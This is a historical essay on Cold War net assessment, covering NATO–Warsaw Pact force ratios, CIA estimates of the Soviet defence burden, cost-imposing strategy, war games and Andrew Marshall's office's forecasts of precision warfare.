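NATO had 42 of its 72 divisions in or near West Germany, and the Warsaw Pact had 40 of its 121 in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The two sides would therefore have begun a crisis with roughly the same number of divisions near the border. The Pact's advantage depended on bringing up its remaining divisions before NATO brought up its own.

It was hard to predict how quickly each side could bring its divisions to the front. Only 52 of the Pact's divisions were fully ready for combat in peacetime, and the least ready had about a fifth of their troops. Estimates of the time needed to fill these divisions, train the men and move them to the front ranged from just over two weeks to four months. Officials estimated that American reserve divisions would need eleven weeks to get ready and cross the Atlantic. Lussier therefore calculated the force ratio for each of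 the first 90 days under three sets of assumptions.

| | Favourable to NATO | Middle | Unfavourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO begins to mobilise | At once | 4 days after the Pact | 7 days after the Pact |
| France fights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia fight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last Soviet divisions are ready | After 90 days | After 60 days | After 25 days |
| Pact to NATO, in equivalents | Below 1 for 40 days, never above 1.3 | 1.9 on day 4, 1.2 on day 9, later about 1.6 | 3.7 on day 2, always above 1.7 |

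Every column uses the same weapons and scores. Whether a T-72 is 18 or 37 per cent better than an M60A1 matters little compared with the differences between the columns. In the middle case, NATO is in most danger during the first week, before its nearest divisions are ready.

Lussier changed four assumptions at once, so the table does not show how much delay alone worsens the ratio for NATO. Excluding France probably accounts for only a little of the change. France's 15 divisions made up a fifth of NATO's divisions but 8 per cent of its equivalents, and without them the fully mobilised ratio would rise only from about 1.5 to about 1.7.

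The ratios also leave out aircraft, in which NATO was stronger. Lussier reports several attempts to express the value of aircraft in terms of ground forces. William Kaufmann, an adviser to several defense secretaries, thought NATO's aircraft were worth two and two-thirds equivalents. Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, estimated that in five weeks NATO aircraft could destroy nine Pact equivalents while Pact aircraft destroyed four of NATO's. A 1979 Pentagon study estimated that NATO aircraft could destroy 17 in a month. The three estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but adding 3 equivalents to NATO's 49 changes the ratio much less than subtracting 17 from the Pact's 75.

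Supplies were another omission, and counting them would have made NATO look weaker. According to *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pact had stored enough in Central Europe for 60 to 90 days of fighting, while some NATO countries had critical supplies for only a few days. Those countries had a shortfall regardless of how many tanks they had.

Years of higher American spending had not closed this shortfall as quickly as people expected, and Davis reports that critics were asking why NATO still could not fight for thirty days. One reason was that planners had greatly raised their estimates of how fast an army would use up ammunition and other stores, so the requirement grew along with the stocks.

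### The 3 to 1 rule

The rule of thumb that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage applies at the point of attack and rests on the defender's advantages in fighting from prepared positions. Soviet military writers were more cautious, wanting at least four or five to one on their main lines of advance. Neither figure can be compared directly with a ratio for the whole front.

An attacker has 90 division equivalents and a defender has 60, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The front has ten sectors, and the defender puts 6 equivalents in each. The attacker uses 48 to match the defender in eight sectors, which leaves 21 for each of the other two. The attacker then has a 3.5 to 1 advantage in those two sectors and isn't outnumbered in any sector.

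Suppose the defender instead keeps 12 equivalents in reserve and spreads the remaining 48 along the front, 4.8 to a sector. The attacker needs only 38.4 to match it in eight sectors and has 51.6 left, or 25.8 for each main attack. If the defender recognises the two threatened sectors in time, it sends 6 equivalents from its reserve to each.

| Defender's plan | Forces in each threatened sector | Local ratio |
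|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 21 against 6 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Reserve of 12, arrives in time | 25.8 against 10.8 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Reserve of 12, arrives too late | 25.8 against 4.8 | 5.4 to 1 |

A reserve that arrives in time brings the attacker's local advantage below 3 to 1, but a late one leaves the defender worse off than having no reserve. With no reserve, an attacker in this example would reach 3 to 1 with 84 equivalents, a front-wide ratio of 1.4 to 1. With a timely reserve, the attacker would need about 103, or 1.7 to 1. This helps explain why experts could not agree on a safe ratio for the whole Central Region. Lussier found that most put the limit between 1.2 and 2.0.

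In a similar illustration, Davis spreads 60 Pact and 40 NATO divisions over eight sectors and finds that the Pact could achieve local ratios of between 2.8:1 and 3.5:1 by attacking in two or three of them. To do so, it would have to accept being outnumbered in the quiet sectors. If it matched NATO there, its ratios in the attack sectors would fall to between 2.3:1 and 3:1.

NATO's eight national corps each defended their own stretch of border, and the northern ones were weaker. The British corps had three divisions, each with less than half the tanks of an American division. In Lussier's middle case, the ratio of Pact to NATO forces facing an American corps farther south stayed at or below 1.5 to 1 after the first few days, while the ratio against the British passed 3 to 1. The 1979 Pentagon study quoted in the CIA article projected for 1984 that the Pact could reach 6.1 to 1 against the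 British and a neighbouring German corps, or 8.3 to 1 if it accepted parity everywhere else. The study warned against using these figures to judge NATO's defence as a whole.

Karber's team tested the scoring method on the German attack of 1940. The totals came out roughly even, with the Allies somewhat ahead in tanks. But the Germans used only 29 divisions against 57 Allied divisions in Flanders and 19 against the 44 behind the Maginot Line, which left 45 to send against the 15 in the Ardennes. There they had an advantage of 3 to 1 in divisions and 4 to 1 in weapon scores. Even perfect totals would not have warned an analyst of this concentration. Scores for each sector would have shown it, but calculating them required already knowing where the German divisions were.

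Scores could still help a government choose among remedies. Lussier estimated that spending $48 billion on better tanks, helicopters and other weapons for American units would lower the Pact's ratio by 2 per cent. An additional American division would do the same for $41 billion. Ditches and other barriers along the border would cost at most $5 billion and might lower the ratio by 20 per cent on the tenth day, when NATO most needed time. She admitted that the effect of barriers was hard to measure, and they would have emphasised the division of Germany. Even so, the estimated difference was large enough for a government to consider before buying the weapons.

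### The dispute in *International Security*

Scholars argued publicly over how NATO's forces compared with the Warsaw Pact's in 1988 and 1989, mostly in the journal *International Security*. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Barry Posen thought NATO had a good chance of holding off a Warsaw Pact attack. Eliot Cohen, who had worked for Marshall, attacked their assumptions in his summer 1988 article "Toward Better Net Assessment".

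Mearsheimer had made his case in 1982. According to Wikipedia's *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, the Pact was too slow to mobilise, and West Germany's towns were a serious obstacle. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe* reports that his argument depended on NATO moving within a week of the Pact and its aircraft not being destroyed on the ground. If so, the Soviets could not build up the local superiority they needed.

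Posen thought the usual counts underrated NATO. His figures for aircraft gave it a net gain of five equivalents in five weeks. NATO also spent much more than the Pact on support troops, who repaired tanks near the battlefield and kept ammunition moving, but the scores gave it no credit for them. He also pointed out that NATO was pessimistic about how fast its own reserves could mobilise and optimistic about the Pact's. Davis, who sets out these arguments, was unsure whether NATO deserved credit for its support troops or simply had too many for a short war.

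Skypek cites Cohen's article for its criticism of relying too heavily on the size and position of forces, and for its view that military questions cannot be separated from political ones. This is a serious problem for Mearsheimer's argument. Whether NATO moved within a week depended on whether its governments were willing to call up their reserves on ambiguous reports, at the risk of provoking the war they feared, and scores for tanks don't measure that willingness. Mearsheimer and Posen replied in the spring of 1989, in an exchange of letters with Cohen, "Reassessing Net Assessment".

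People who expected NATO to lose also had estimates. General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe until 1987, said that after about a week he would have to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons. Like Mearsheimer's, his figure was about time, and the disagreement was largely over what NATO and the Warsaw Pact would each manage to do in the first week or two. Both camps could find support in Lussier's table, where NATO is safe if it reacts at once to a slow opponent and in serious trouble if it waits seven days and faces a fast one.

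A second dispute was over the 3 to 1 rule itself. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution criticised Mearsheimer for relying on the rule and cited Trevor Dupuy's research on past battles. Mearsheimer questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy defended it in the summer of 1989, and the editors then ended the debate. The institute, which is named after Dupuy, thinks he exposed errors in Mearsheimer's argument.

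Epstein preferred a model that followed losses and retreats day by day. When Lussier ran it, the American corps lost no ground and the northern corps fell back a long way, which matched the pattern in the static scores. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods used the same assumptions about who attacked whom, and neither allowed for leadership or morale.

Davis, whose work on war games owed a good deal to Marshall's encouragement, thought that a single best estimate was meaningless. In his games, small changes in the assumptions often reversed the result, and a measure that saved NATO in one scenario was almost irrelevant in another. He called some of the recent optimistic books and papers "outrageously rosy", but believed that the balance was much better than the pessimists claimed. Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, wrote that saying the balance is better than other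 people think is "analytically without content". The complaint is fair, since NATO needed to know whether it could hold the border, and other people's opinions did not show that.

The argument has continued since the Warsaw Pact dissolved. White (2017) argued in *Mearsheimer's Folly* that Mearsheimer's claims about NATO's capability were "clearly wrong".

### What the archives settled

After 1989, historians could read some of the Pact's own papers. Under a 1964 war plan, the Czechoslovak army would advance across southern Germany and into France, towards Lyon, in little more than a week. In 2005 the Polish government opened its Warsaw Pact files, which included records of a 1979 exercise in which Pact forces reached the Rhine in seven days. East German records show that the East German army kept about 85 per cent of its soldiers on duty or close to barracks at all times so that units could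 leave within hours.

Western analysts had therefore been right to expect a fast offensive and to worry about the divisions nearest the border. But both plans began with an attack by NATO and assumed that the two sides would use nuclear weapons. A ratio of tanks and artillery is of little use in assessing such a war. The papers are also a poor guide to what Soviet leaders intended, because armies plan for many wars that their governments do not want.

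The records do not settle the main points of the 1988 dispute. Most of the Soviet General Staff's war plans remain closed. Exercises cannot show how quickly a half-manned division in Ukraine or Belarus would have reached Germany, or whether Polish soldiers would have fought once it arrived. No Pact archive can show how long NATO's governments would have taken to mobilise.

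## Estimating costs: the Soviet defence burden

A Western analyst could know how many tanks the Soviet Union had without knowing how hard it was for the country to pay for its divisions every year. The usual measure of this difficulty was the defence burden, which is military spending as a share of a country's total output, or gross national product (GNP). Estimating it was the closest Marshall's office came to asking whether a state could sustain its commitments, although it was asking about the Soviet Union rather than the United States.

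Marshall complained that people confused the burden of a country's military effort with its size. In a paper that the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, he explained that analysts measure size to compare one country's military effort with another's, so they have to value both in the same currency. To judge burden, which is about how long a country can and will keep paying, they have to compare its spending with its own economy, at its own prices.

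Two countries with military programmes of similar size can bear very different economic burdens. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union's military programmes in 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, about 15 per cent more than the $204 billion the United States was spending. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the agency's estimate of Soviet GNP that year as 55 per cent of the American figure, so the burden on the Soviet economy was roughly twice that on the American economy.

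### How to price an army

Moscow published a defence budget, but few people in the West believed it, so the CIA built its own. Its analysts listed the men, ships, aircraft and missiles they could see, along with the training and maintenance that went with them. They estimated what all this would cost in dollars if the United States bought and ran the same forces. For the cost in roubles, they used a Soviet price if they had one. Otherwise they multiplied the dollar cost by a conversion ratio, which depended on how efficient they thought Soviet industry was at making that kind of thing. Then they added up the roubles and divided by GNP:

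burden = sum of (number of each item × rouble cost of one) ÷ GNP in roubles

The conversion ratios varied a good deal between weapons. In the CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), 300 million roubles of interceptor aircraft are worth $720 million, or $2.40 to the rouble, while 100 million roubles of missile defences around Moscow are worth $165 million, or $1.65 to the rouble.

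An invented example shows how much each step matters. A country called Red buys 1,000 tanks a year that would cost $1 million each to build in an American factory. Analysts believe Red spends half a rouble to produce what would cost a dollar in America, so they price the tanks at 500 million roubles. The rest of Red's defence costs 300 million roubles and its GNP is 10 billion, which makes the burden 8 per cent. The analysts then find mistakes in this estimate.

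| Correction | Dollar cost of tanks | Defence spending in roubles | GNP in roubles | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | 0.8 billion | 10 billion | 8% |
| Red buys 1,200 tanks | $1.2 billion | 0.9 billion | 10 billion | 9% |
| GNP is only 8 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.8 billion | 8 billion | 10% |
| A dollar's worth of tank costs a full rouble | $1.0 billion | 1.3 billion | 10 billion | 13% |
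| All three | $1.2 billion | 1.5 billion | 8 billion | 19% |

The price correction raises the estimated burden most, even though Red has the same tanks and their dollar cost has not changed. The analysts have only learned that Red's tank factories are half as efficient as they thought. The errors also compound, so the corrections add nearly 11 percentage points when made together, while their separate effects total only 8.

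Analysts disagreed about which ratio to calculate. *Many Burdens of Defense*, an article in the CIA's own journal, lists several statements then in use, including that defence took 8 per cent of Soviet GNP in rouble prices and 11 per cent in dollar prices. Marshall thought the dollar percentage was no guide to the burden, because dollar prices reflect what Americans give up to make a tank. He also distrusted rouble prices, because officials set them and they often had little to do with actual costs.

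### The 1976 revision

For years the CIA had estimated that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP. In May 1976 it announced that the share had been 11 to 13 per cent since 1970. After obtaining what it called an unusually large body of new information, the agency had raised its estimate of spending in 1970 from 29 billion roubles to between 40 and 50 billion, depending on how broadly one defined defence.

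The CIA's figure for Soviet GNP in 1970 was about 381 billion roubles, so the arithmetic is simple:

- old estimate: 29 ÷ 381 = 7.6 per cent
- new estimate, narrow definition: 40 ÷ 381 = 10.5 per cent
- new estimate, broad definition: 50 ÷ 381 = 13.1 per cent

About 90 per cent of the increase came from corrected prices and costs, and the rest from larger programmes. If the middle of the new range is taken as 45 billion roubles, larger programmes account for about 1.6 billion of the 16-billion-rouble increase. On their own they would have raised the burden from 7.6 to 8.0 per cent.

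The CIA therefore did not change its view of how strong the Soviet forces were, and its estimates of their dollar cost hardly changed. Its new figures meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought and that Soviet leaders were giving up more to maintain the same forces. An American official could be reassured that the Soviet economy was under more strain, or alarmed that the leaders had evidently been willing to bear it.

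Many officials lost confidence in the CIA's numbers, even though the agency had by then become much better at observing the Soviet forces themselves. Noren, who defends the agency's record, says that David Chu, an assistant secretary of defense, later told a review panel that distrust was increasing, particularly of the ratio of defense spending to GNP.

### Marshall's higher figure

Marshall had disputed the old estimate eight months before the CIA gave it up. In his September 1975 paper he put the burden at 10 to 20 per cent of GNP. He thought the agency had left out a good deal of military activity and priced much of the rest too low.

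Some of the activity that earlier estimates missed was openly visible. A new review suggested that they had overlooked about 600,000 military personnel. The education ministry paid between 75,000 and 100,000 instructors to give young people military training before they were called up. Marshall also believed the state was putting civilian factories in remote places partly for defence reasons, which raised their costs. Troops in the Soviet Far East cost about 1.5 times as much as troops elsewhere, and perhaps twice as much, because they were far from their suppliers and the climate was harsh.

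On prices, he argued that military laboratories got the best scientists without paying their full value. Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly charged too much of their overheads to the civilian side. His best evidence came from the CIA, which had studied Soviet maritime publications and found that a major warship without its weapons and electronics cost more than twice as many roubles as the agency had estimated.

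The revised figure of 11 to 13 per cent fell within Marshall's range, near the bottom. The match is less impressive because the top of his range was twice the bottom, and because he was drawing on evidence that the intelligence agencies were already studying. Some of that evidence suggested that total Soviet spending was about double their estimates. But he was right about the direction of the error and its main cause.

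Critics also wanted to include the "costs of empire", meaning what Moscow spent to support its allies and clients. Noren reports that counting these costs, along with civil defence and similar items, raised Soviet spending relative to American spending by only a couple of percentage points in the 1980s.

By 1982 Marshall was worried that the estimate might jump again. He wrote to Harry Rowen, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, about a letter from a professor whose name the CIA has removed from the released copy. Both letters are in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Ruble Estimates of Defense Burden* (1982). The professor had drawn up a table of estimates for a single year, 1980, using the CIA's own methods and data:

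| Method | Burden at established Soviet prices |
|---|---|
| Official estimate, in 1970 prices | 12.4% |
| Same, adding 4 per cent hidden inflation a year | 18.8% |
| Machinery left over after civilian uses, in 1980 prices | 20.3% |

The middle row shows how much a price assumption can change an estimate. Inflation of 4 per cent a year raises prices by 48 per cent over ten years. The professor applied this rate to all defence spending, although the CIA had been referring to military machinery. He also valued GNP with an official index that showed no such inflation. If all prices had risen equally, the burden would not have changed. Maurice Ernst, the national intelligence officer for economics, phoned Marshall to say that the professor had misunderstood hidden inflation.

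Marshall thought the letter had "some plausibility", but he was mainly concerned about how to explain a jump from about 15 per cent to about 20. Although he disputed the CIA's figures, he told Rowen that the Department of Defense had "a great stake in the continued production and repute of these estimates."

In The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014), the political scientist Michael Desch finds this rather convenient. He quotes a 1991 letter in which Marshall praised the CIA's cost estimates as the major foundation of his office's work comparing military investment. But Marshall had been fairly consistent. In 1975 he said that the burden figures were poor, but that the dollar comparisons showed the trend correctly, whether or not their level was right.

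### How the estimates held up

The CIA also had trouble estimating the trend. Soviet spending on new weapons stopped growing in about 1975, but the CIA did not announce this until 1983. In the meantime, it kept reporting that total defence spending was rising by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Noren says that senior people in the CIA and the Department of Defense strongly resisted the correction because it came in the middle of President Ronald Reagan's military build-up.

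By 1989 the published estimates of the burden differed as much as ever. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, put it at 3 per cent, while Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, admitted to 9. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 15 to 17 per cent. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that favoured higher American defence spending, estimated 23 to 25.

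Critics who thought the CIA's estimate was still too low increasingly questioned its figures for the whole economy. Rowen and the RAND economist Charles Wolf edited a book on the subject, *The Impoverished Superpower*. In the opening chapter, according to Reason's *Revenge of the Skeptics*, the Swedish economist Anders Åslund argued that hidden inflation and unreliable Soviet statistics made the economy look bigger than it was. He thought it might not have grown at all in the early 1980s, while the CIA estimated growth of 1.9 per cent a year. Five years of that error would make the GNP figure about 10 per cent too large, so a true burden of 16.5 per cent would appear to be 15 per cent.

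Wolf went further than this. He thought Soviet GNP was at most 30 per cent of America's, when the CIA said about 50, and that the defence burden was close to 25 per cent. The second claim nearly follows from the first. If estimated military spending stays the same and estimated GNP falls from 50 to 30 per cent of America's, a burden of 15 per cent becomes 25. Noren replies that no realistic correction would bring Soviet GNP below 40 per cent of America's. At 40 per cent, the same arithmetic gives a burden of about 19 per cent.

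Noren's main defence of the CIA is that nobody else based an estimate on a count of actual forces. *Soviet Defense Spending* (1999), the history he wrote with Noel Firth, concludes that without the CIA's estimates Americans would have been more alarmed and spent much more on defence. Rival calculations had Soviet spending growing by more than 10 per cent a year. The argument is plausible, but Noren was defending work he had helped to do. A committee under the economist James Millar, which reviewed the CIA's record for a House committee, praised its work on the economy but thought its estimates of defence spending relied on thin data and questionable methods.

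Opening the archives did not produce one agreed figure for Soviet defence spending. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, was still examining new evidence more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Making the rival spend

Marshall wanted to know what the Soviet Union could afford partly to help the United States compete more cleverly. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of his report on long-term competition with the Soviets, urges the United States to work out what kind of contest it is in, clarify its aims and become a strong competitor. Desch quotes Marshall as calling the arms competition "for planning purposes, endless". If the competition has no end, raising the opponent's costs every year is worth more than gaining a temporary lead.

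Strategists call such a policy cost-imposing, and the standard example is the American bomber. Bombers could cross the Soviet Union's enormous border from several directions. If Moscow spent more on radars, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles in response than the bombers cost, the United States would gain even if the bombers never flew a mission. Air defences also suited the United States because they could not attack anyone else's territory. In the 1980s the Department of Defense made this general approach official in its Competitive Strategies Initiative.

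The Pentagon had faced the same problem as the defender in the 1960s, when it studied how to protect American industry from Soviet missiles. Noren quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the results, which relied on the CIA's dollar estimates. For each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend $3 to protect 70 per cent of its industry, or $2 to protect 60 per cent. The studies found that every combination of defences was a losing proposition. A country facing such ratios can decide not to build the defences, in which case its opponent imposes no cost on it.

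Bombers were a better choice because Moscow clearly did want to defend itself against them. Balzer (2024) reports that Marshall and Loftus traced this to the German invasion of 1941, which had left the Soviets inclined to invest heavily in air defence. The country also had a separate air defence service, which held a leading position in the military establishment and could argue for funding.

### Would Moscow have spent the money anyway?

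The trouble is that a country with such a strong inclination might have bought the air defences without any encouragement. The cost that the bombers imposed is only the difference they made:

imposed cost = Red's air defence spending with Blue's bombers − its spending without them

Suppose that Blue spends $5 billion a year on bombers and Red spends the equivalent of $10 billion on air defence. An analyst who compares these totals will conclude that Red spends $2 for every $1 that Blue spends. That ratio depends on the dollar equivalent of Red's spending, which nobody can observe.

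| Red's air defence spending without the bombers | Cost the bombers impose | Cost to Red per dollar Blue spends |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $2.00 |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | $0.80 |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | $0.20 |

In the lower two rows, Blue spends more than it forces Red to spend. The bombers may still be worth having because they can bomb targets, but Blue could not justify them by the cost to Red alone.

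There is evidence that much Soviet spending was habit. The United States retired more than a thousand medium-range bombers in the first half of the 1960s as missiles took over their work, yet in 1967 the Soviet Union was still investing 300 million roubles a year in interceptors and about 200 million in a new long-range anti-aircraft missile. Hundreds of larger American bombers remained, however, so this evidence is not conclusive. Together the two programmes made up about 2.5 per cent of the 20.4 billion roubles that the CIA estimated for all Soviet military and space spending that year. These figures exclude crews, radars and older missiles, but they suggest that new air defences were a fairly small part of the burden.

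Other evidence points to a Soviet reaction. In 1988 the CIA concluded that Soviet planners used intelligence about Western weapons programmes when deciding what to buy. But they fitted their purchases into five-year plans, so any response could be slow. American defence spending began to climb in the late 1970s, while Soviet weapons purchases stayed level until 1984 and then rose for about three years. Noren lists the connection between the two as a question for historians.

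Desch points out that Marshall was inconsistent about what drove Soviet forces. In his early work Marshall argued that they were mainly the product of internal politics, but in 1999 he wrote that "every action creates a reaction". The two views are compatible if American bombers strengthened the Soviet air defence service in its arguments with the other services. But the more that service could have obtained without the bombers, the less of its spending can be attributed to them. The bombers probably helped to sustain high Soviet spending on air defence, but claims that they cost Moscow more than they cost Washington rest on a guess about what Moscow would otherwise have done.

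### Thirty years at about 15 per cent

The CIA's final estimates, in 1982 prices, put the Soviet defence burden at 24 per cent of GNP in 1951 and 14 per cent in 1959. From 1960 to 1990 it stayed between 14 and 16 per cent. The burden was highest when Stalin's rule was secure and about average just before the state collapsed, so the ratio alone would not have predicted when the collapse would happen.

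What changed was the growth of the economy. A CIA projection in 1982 had GNP growing by less than 2 per cent a year in the 1980s and assumed that defence would grow by 4.5 per cent. Starting from an economy of 100 and a burden of 15 per cent, and using 2 per cent for growth, the results are:

| | GNP | Defence | Left for everything else | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15% |
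| After 10 years | 122 | 23 | 99 | 19% |
| After 20 years | 149 | 36 | 112 | 24% |

In these figures, the output left for non-defence uses grows by only about 1.5 per cent a year at first, and a growing population and new factories have to share it. The CIA expected consumption per person to fall after 1985. Cost estimates are useful for this sort of warning because they show what a commitment is crowding out and how quickly. But even after twenty years the burden only reaches its 1951 level, and an analyst cannot tell from the table when people will refuse to go on bearing it.

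Marshall had made much the same point in 1975, writing that leaders might feel a growing burden even if defence took a constant share of GNP, because they wanted other things they could not have. Some officials could also benefit from spending that others saw as a cost. He thought analysts needed to know how the leaders saw the expense. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) found little sign that cost had strongly influenced Soviet leaders' decisions on weapons and forces. They had kept defence well funded even when the economy was growing slowly.

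Scholars still disagree about when Soviet leaders became seriously concerned about decline. According to Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, William Wohlforth dated this concern to about 1982 or 1983, but Mark Kramer found Politburo records full of apprehension in 1980. Their concern did not make the leaders cut spending. According to a 1989 intelligence estimate, since released by the CIA, Gorbachev first tried to reduce the burden by making the defence sector more efficient, and changed course only in 1988, when growth had failed to recover.

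In July 1984 the CIA judged that the slowdown was unlikely, by 1990, to cause widespread unrest, bring significant liberalisation or produce leaders with very different foreign policies. Gorbachev took power eight months later. Noren blames the collapse on misfortunes, including falling energy prices, the Chernobyl accident and bad harvests, and on half-finished reforms that wrecked the old planning system before markets could replace it. Nationalist movements then broke up the country. Even an accurate estimate of the defence burden in 1984 would not have covered any of these developments.

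Marshall remained sceptical that costs could force a government to change its policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* describes an expert who predicted in 1998 that American sanctions would make India's debt too expensive for it to keep its nuclear weapons. Marshall thought this was an illusion. India kept them, and two decades later it was deploying them on aircraft, missiles and submarines.

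## Looking decades ahead: war games, precision weapons and China

Marshall distrusted confident predictions like the one about India, but his office still had to think about wars that might be decades away. It could not count forces that did not exist yet or price weapons that nobody had designed, so it used scenarios, war games and long essays on how warfare was changing. Yang (2025) writes in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the office looked ten to fifty years ahead. Its admirers say it foresaw both precision warfare and the rise of China.

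### How a war game works

Skypek describes a basic game with three teams. Blue and Red play the two sides, and Control is a neutral referee. Control sets the opening situation, tells each team what it could plausibly know, and decides what happens when their moves conflict.

The dispute over the valley that Blue holds and Red claims would make a good war game. Control tells the Blue players that Red is moving railway wagons towards the border for its annual exercise, and they argue for two days about whether to respond. Control then announces an attack, works out from the timetables that 300 Red tanks will face 190 Blue tanks on the fifth day, and asks both teams what they will do. The Blue players try to load more trains and discover that they can't under their orders until parliament votes. An analyst could have calculated the tank numbers without a game, but might never have foreseen the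 argument or the rule the players had forgotten.

Skypek thinks games also guard against mirror-imaging, because analysts learn how each side sees the other. That protection depends on how well the Red players know the opponent they represent. An officer who has spent a whole career in American units may have the opponent act as American forces would.

The result of a game is not a probability. Suppose Blue loses the valley in eight games out of ten, and all ten begin with a surprise attack. If only one war in ten would really begin that way, and Blue would lose one in ten of the others, then:

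chance that Blue loses a war = (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.17

Only the 0.8 comes from the games, and someone has to guess the other figures. Even the 0.8 might change with different players or a different referee.

In 2002, the US military's Joint Forces Command held a war game called Millennium Challenge. *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a review that the Office of Net Assessment commissioned from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, describes the game. In its account, the Red team had the forces that Iran was likely to have by 2007, and it opened with a surprise attack that sank sixteen American ships in the Persian Gulf. The team's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, complained afterwards that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted". The sinkings showed one way to lose a fleet, but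 not how likely Iran was to try it. A scripted game is even less useful, because the organisers have chosen the outcome in advance.

### The military-technical revolution

The office got the idea for its best-known forecast from the Soviet Union. In the late 1970s, Marshall's staff noticed Soviet officers writing that warfare had begun to change in major ways. The officers expected armies to link long-range sensors, precision-guided weapons and automated command in a network that could find a target and hit it almost at once. They called this network a reconnaissance-strike complex.

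The Americans were already building the parts through Assault Breaker, a programme the Pentagon's research agency began in 1978 to hit tank columns far behind the front. Watts (2013) explains in *The Evolution of Precision Strike* that this worried Moscow because the Soviet Union had spent the previous decade buying tanks and aircraft for a war in central Europe, and the new weapons threatened to cancel the advantage they gave it.

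In December 1990 Marshall told Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to put aside the European balance and find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich's assessment went round the Pentagon in July 1992, and CSBA, which he later directed, published it as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). He argued that such a revolution needs four elements:

- new technology, which in this case meant better sensors and computers, accurate long-range weapons and realistic simulations;
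- military systems that put the technology to use, preferably as parts of a network;
- new ways of operating, such as striking targets across a whole country at once instead of fighting through the front line first;
- organisations that suit the new operations, with junior commanders who have the information to act on their own.

Krepinevich used the fall of France to show why the first two were not enough. In 1940 the French, like the Germans, had tanks, aircraft and radios, but they were ready to use them only to "wage World War I more effectively". He expected organisation to be the hardest part, because young officers would not risk their careers on a new idea unless senior officers protected and promoted them.

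He predicted that forces might become ten or more times as effective as those of the previous one or two decades, and that the change could take another decade or two. War would become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which anything sensors could track would probably be destroyed. Tanks, manned aircraft, large warships and large satellites were "sunset systems" that would gradually matter less. He compared the 1991 Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, which gave an early glimpse of what tanks could do, and thought the United States was at a stage like the early 1920s.

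The assessment also described an opponent that might defeat this technology. Krepinevich called it the "Streetfighter State" and thought it was arguably the most formidable threat of the next ten to twenty years. It would have missiles and perhaps nuclear weapons but avoid open battle. It would hide its forces among civilians, use terrorism and insurgency, and try to make any war long and bloody.

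In his covering memorandum to the defense secretary, included in the Office of Net Assessment's declassified *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall called the assessment's conclusions "somewhat tentative". He thought the most capable potential competitors were America's allies, who had little reason to compete, and that Russia would be unable to compete effectively for a decade or more.

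In a memorandum of May 1994, Marshall was still calling the revolution in military affairs "a hypothesis or conjecture". *Marshall at the Revolution* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) prints extracts. Pentagon planning then centred on two regional wars against moderately sized opponents, and Marshall complained that it paid too little attention to major competitors who might emerge in 20 to 30 years. He wanted to spend the next ten to twenty years experimenting, and would have cut the forces further to pay for it.

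### How the precision forecasts held up

American air forces did change quickly. CSBA reports that 92 per cent of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq were unguided. In the 2003 campaign the total was under 28,000, and 65 per cent were guided. These figures imply about 18,000 guided munitions in each war, so the guided share rose because the United States used far fewer unguided ones.

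The predicted tenfold gain is harder to credit as foresight, because the 1991 war had already ended more than a year before the assessment appeared. Using evidence from that war, a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that a ton of guided weapons achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. The gain also depended on the target. Watts points out that American aircraft had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even after a launch had revealed their position.

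Many American observers expected other countries to copy these methods quickly, but two decades later the United States still had a near-monopoly. Watts gives two reasons. Other countries had less need to strike targets on the far side of the world, and linking sensors, weapons and commanders in a working network was extraordinarily difficult. Krepinevich had foreseen the second problem. He thought a rival could buy a particular weapon much more easily than it could learn to integrate many, although he also thought a permanent American monopoly was impractical.

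Watts calls the warning about street fighters prescient. The insurgents whom American troops fought in Iraq and Afghanistan did hide among civilians and prolong the war, but they were not states and had no nuclear weapons or cruise missiles. The Pentagon also made little use of the warning. Most of its games and studies of future war in the 1990s assumed a rival with its own long-range precision weapons, and American forces had still not fought such an opponent by 2013.

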